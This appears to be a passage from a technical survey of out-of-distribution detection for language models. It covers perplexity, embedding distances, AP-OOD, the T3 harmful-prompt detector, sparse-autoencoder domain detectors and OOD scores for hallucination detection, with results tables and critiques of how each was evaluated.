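Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length that makes raw likelihood misleading. For example, if the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10 however long the text is. A model that has learned its training data well should predict similar text well, so high perplexity suggests that the text is unlike that data.

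In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this with OLMo, a model whose pre-training data, Dolma, is public. They made altered versions of a set of simple true and false statements, for example by adding typos or changing the word order, and counted how often each run of six tokens appeared in Dolma. Versions of the set with higher average counts tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

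This correlation is reasonable support for using perplexity, but it accounts for only about half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). It also comes from about a dozen versions of one dataset, so it doesn't show how well perplexity ranks individual messages.

Translation into French or Spanish was an exception, as it barely changed the statements' perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B, presumably because the model had been trained on plenty of text in both languages. Perplexity would therefore do little to help a bank that serves customers only in English detect a message written in French.

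Hofmann's group also treated the pre-training data itself as ID in one test. They used Pythia-160M, a small decoder trained on a public collection called the Pile, with OOD texts such as tweets, clinical notes and posts from the forum 4chan. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, higher than the two distance scores, Mahalanobis (0.678) and nearest neighbours (0.653). In the classification tests, distances usually did better than output-based scores. The order may have reversed here because pre-training text is so varied that nearly anything lies close to some part of it. Perplexity was still no better than guessing on companies' annual reports (0.483), and the test covers only one very small model.

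### Summaries and translations

A model that writes summaries has no classes, but its training articles still define an ID distribution. Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS-large, an encoder-decoder fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles from the XSUM dataset. They also trained a smaller model to translate English to French. They kept both models fixed while fitting the detectors, but neither is frozen in the sense used in the classification tests, because both had already been trained on the ID task.

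The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. The first four scores use embeddings of the input, and the last uses the perplexity of the text the model generates. Deep SVDD is one of the deep detectors from Text-ADBench.

| Score | Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | Summaries: average of four OOD sets | Translation: average of eight OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.690 (92.2%) | 0.884 (39.7%) | 0.710 (80.5%) |
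| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 (99.4%) | 0.804 (60.6%) | 0.710 (80.3%) |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 (74.2%) | 0.916 (27.8%) | 0.697 (83.1%) |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 (12.9%) | 0.989 (4.7%) | 0.748 (75.3%) |
| Output perplexity | 0.417 (77.8%) | 0.638 (63.2%) | 0.723 (77.1%) |

The Mahalanobis score almost perfectly separates BBC articles from casual chat conversations (0.998), which are far-OOD. But it accepts as in-distribution 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which differ mainly in publisher. RoBERTa also detected background shifts poorly after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could be the cause here too. Hofmann and colleagues did not test PEGASUS before it was fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles, so their results can't show whether it is.

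The perplexity of the summaries does worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, possibly because the model produces stock sentences that are easy to predict. Ren and colleagues earlier saw a summariser trained on BBC articles respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Such a sentence can have low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary.

### How averaging can hide the evidence

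The first three scores in the table use the average of a text's token embeddings. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which this fails. Suppose every ID text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has two tokens, with embeddings (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have the average (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them, even though they have no token embeddings in common.

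Their method, AP-OOD, starts from another way of writing the squared Mahalanobis distance, as a sum over directions w_j:

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

Here z̄ is the text's average embedding and μ is the average over ID texts. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which token s gets a weight proportional to exp(β w_j · z_s), and computes μ the same way from all the ID tokens. When β = 0, all tokens get equal weight, and with enough directions the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Increasing β gives more weight to tokens whose embeddings point along w_j.

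In the toy example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two ID tokens have values of 2 and −2 along w and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The ID reference is also 1.93, so the squared distance from it is 0 for ID texts and about 3.7 for OOD texts.

The detector learns its directions from 100,000 ID texts. Training reduces the ID distances, and an added term, −log ‖w_j‖², keeps the directions from shrinking to zero.

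An ablation on the summarisation task suggests that the gain comes from the weighting. With equal weights, the detector's average FPR95 was 58.6%, compared with 4.0% at β = 0.25. In Xiao and Fan's embedding tests, averaging also often did worse than using the final token. But the method doesn't entirely avoid OOD examples, because Hofmann and colleagues used general web text as stand-in outliers when choosing β and other settings.

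In translation, AP-OOD still accepts three-quarters of the OOD inputs, and output perplexity is more competitive. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the task. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about its next word even on familiar material, whereas a sentence has fewer good translations. The test data may also be part of the problem. Three of the eight OOD sets are news texts from WMT15, the translation campaign that also supplied the training data, so they may not be far outside the ID distribution.

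Checking the input before generating summaries can save a lot of computing. For a batch of 32 articles, the encoder took 28 milliseconds and AP-OOD took 6.6, while generating the summaries took about 35 seconds.

The summarisation results support using embeddings rather than output-based scores, but they also show that simple distances are not always nearly perfect. Hofmann and colleagues did not vary the size of the summarisation or translation model.

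### Harmful prompts as departures from typical ones

Developers of a general assistant can also define "in-distribution" as ordinary, safe use. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant) and treated harmful text as OOD. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe examples, unlike most safety filters, which learn from harmful ones.

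T3 computes four numbers for each new prompt from each of three frozen embedding models. It draws a ball around every stored safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. The first number shows whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and the second depends on how many contain it. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, and the other two numbers show how many safe prompts it contains and whether it contains any. A one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture model then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are typical of safe prompts.

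According to the published formulas, the size of the ball around a new prompt depends on the other prompts in the test batch. The same prompt could therefore get a different score in a different batch, which would matter for a system that handles messages one at a time.

The table compares the AUROC of T3, using the support vector machine, with that of DuoGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text.

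| Dataset | Kind of text | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Abusive language | 0.994 | 0.827 |
| Civil Comments | Abusive language | 0.968 | 0.879 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.958 | 0.824 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests | 0.580 | 0.842 |

T3 does very well on abusive language but performs close to chance on two sets of harmful requests. This resembles the difference between far-OOD and near-OOD detection. Insulting online comments differ from ordinary instructions in both form and content, whereas harmful requests differ mainly in content.

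The choice of safe examples makes the good results hard to interpret. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from each benchmark but the safe ones from their own collection of prompts, so a detector that flagged every online comment, polite or abusive, could score well on Civil Comments. Their stable results in more than 14 languages have the same problem. The paper describes the safe text as English, so a detector that rejected everything in German would score well on the German test. A fairer test would include harmless comments and harmless German prompts.

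OR-Bench comes closer to this, because it measures how often a filter rejects safe prompts that look risky. With thresholds set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the mixture version of T3 wrongly flagged 22.2% of safe ones. DuoGuard flagged 43.5%, and another filter, LlamaGuard 3-1B, flagged 14.8%.

The nine older OOD scores in the main comparison did badly, often with an AUROC below 0.7 on abusive language and below 0.5 on harmful requests. But plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 in a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. So simple distances can work on this problem, at least when the harmful text looks very different from the safe prompts. The main results use one fixed set of embedding models, so they don't show how model size affects the results.

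### Keeping a model to one domain

Companies increasingly divide work between specialised AI agents, and each agent needs a way to reject requests meant for another. Shaheen and Mendelson designed a sparse-autoencoder detector for this purpose. It uses the internal activations of a frozen Gemma 2 model and needs only examples of requests within the agent's domain.

At each layer, the detector keeps the ten strongest features out of about 16,000, after removing those that are common in all kinds of text. From the ID texts, it estimates how likely feature j is in one layer when feature i was active in the layer before:

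p(j | i) = (C_ij + α) / (N_i + αD)

C_ij is the number of times the pair occurred, N_i is the total for all pairs that start with i, and D is the number of features. The constant α keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. The score is the average of −log p over all pairs of active features, so it rises when a text produces unusual transitions. If N_i is 1,000, D is 16,384 and α is 1, then −log p is about 5.1 for a pair seen 100 times and about 9.8 for an unseen pair.

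The transitions add information beyond the features alone. In a simpler version of the method, checking only which features were active gave an average AUROC of 0.845, while checking transitions between neighbouring layers gave 0.916. The autoencoder also matters, since on news topics the same kind of sequence model reached 0.912 with the autoencoder's features but only 0.753 with the raw activations.

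This is one of the few studies here to vary model size, and the effect was mixed. Going from 2 to 9 billion parameters helped on CLINC150 but hurt on AG News. It also improved detection on all four far-OOD tests with newsgroup posts as ID data, most clearly against IMDB reviews (0.917 to 0.954). But the larger model did worse on both of the other near-OOD tests, dropping from 0.970 to 0.900 on SNIPS. The likelihood ratio was better than the new detector on every far-OOD test at both sizes.

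These results suggest that larger frozen models are not always better at near-OOD detection. They are weaker evidence about agents, because Shaheen and Mendelson tested on the usual classification datasets rather than requests that real agents had received.

### Is a wrong answer an out-of-distribution input?

A language model's false or unsupported output is often called a hallucination. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested LLaMA) use the term for any incorrect answer and try to detect such answers with scores developed for OOD detection. They treat each step of text generation as classification, with each token in the model's vocabulary as a class.

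Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting wrong answers. Suppose a bank's assistant correctly names the first American in space. An OOD detector should flag the question because it is unrelated to banking, but a detector of wrong answers should accept the response. The reverse applies when the assistant makes an arithmetic mistake in a routine request about a transfer fee.

Many OOD scores need statistics about the training data, such as the average embedding, which outsiders can't compute for a large language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace this average with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. In models whose output layer has no constant terms, that point is simply zero. They then use two scores. The first, NCI, reduces in such models to the highest logit divided by the length of the embedding z:

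NCI = (w_top · z) / ‖z‖

Here w_top is the output layer's weight vector for the most likely token. The second, fDBD, measures how far the embedding would have to move before another token c became more likely:

fDBD = (w_top − w_c) · z / (‖w_top − w_c‖ ‖z‖)

fDBD is averaged over the alternative tokens, and both NCI and fDBD are then averaged over the whole answer. Low values suggest an error. For example, if the embedding has length 5 and the top two logits are 10 and 7, NCI is 2. If the two weight vectors are 1 apart, fDBD for that pair is 0.6. Raising the second logit to 9.5 leaves NCI unchanged but lowers fDBD to 0.1, because the two logits are now much closer.

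With Llama 3.2 3B, fDBD had an AUROC of 0.692 on commonsense questions and 0.764 on school mathematics, compared with 0.632 and 0.696 for the answer's perplexity. Neither score requires stored examples, further training or more than one answer per question. fDBD's advantage can shrink on short factual answers, where the scores average over only a few tokens.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also tested five sizes of Qwen3 on the commonsense questions. The table gives AUROC.

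| Score | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.584 |
| NCI | 0.578 | 0.589 | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.645 |
| fDBD | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.657 |

Error detection improves up to 8 billion parameters and is slightly worse at 32 billion. But each model makes different mistakes, so the detector has a different set of wrong answers to find at each size. The results also don't bear on the classification findings, because all the questions in each test come from one dataset and are therefore in-distribution by the usual definition.

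Unfamiliar wording and errors may still be related. Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's embeddings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but they got worse as typos and other changes raised the perplexity. However, their performance did not consistently fall more on subjects that had higher perplexity to begin with.

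The decline looked steeper in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one, with slopes of −1.53 and −0.43. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1. The slopes must depend on the units of at least one variable, so it is risky to compare models with different ranges of perplexity. When the researchers instead asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, larger models were slightly more robust.
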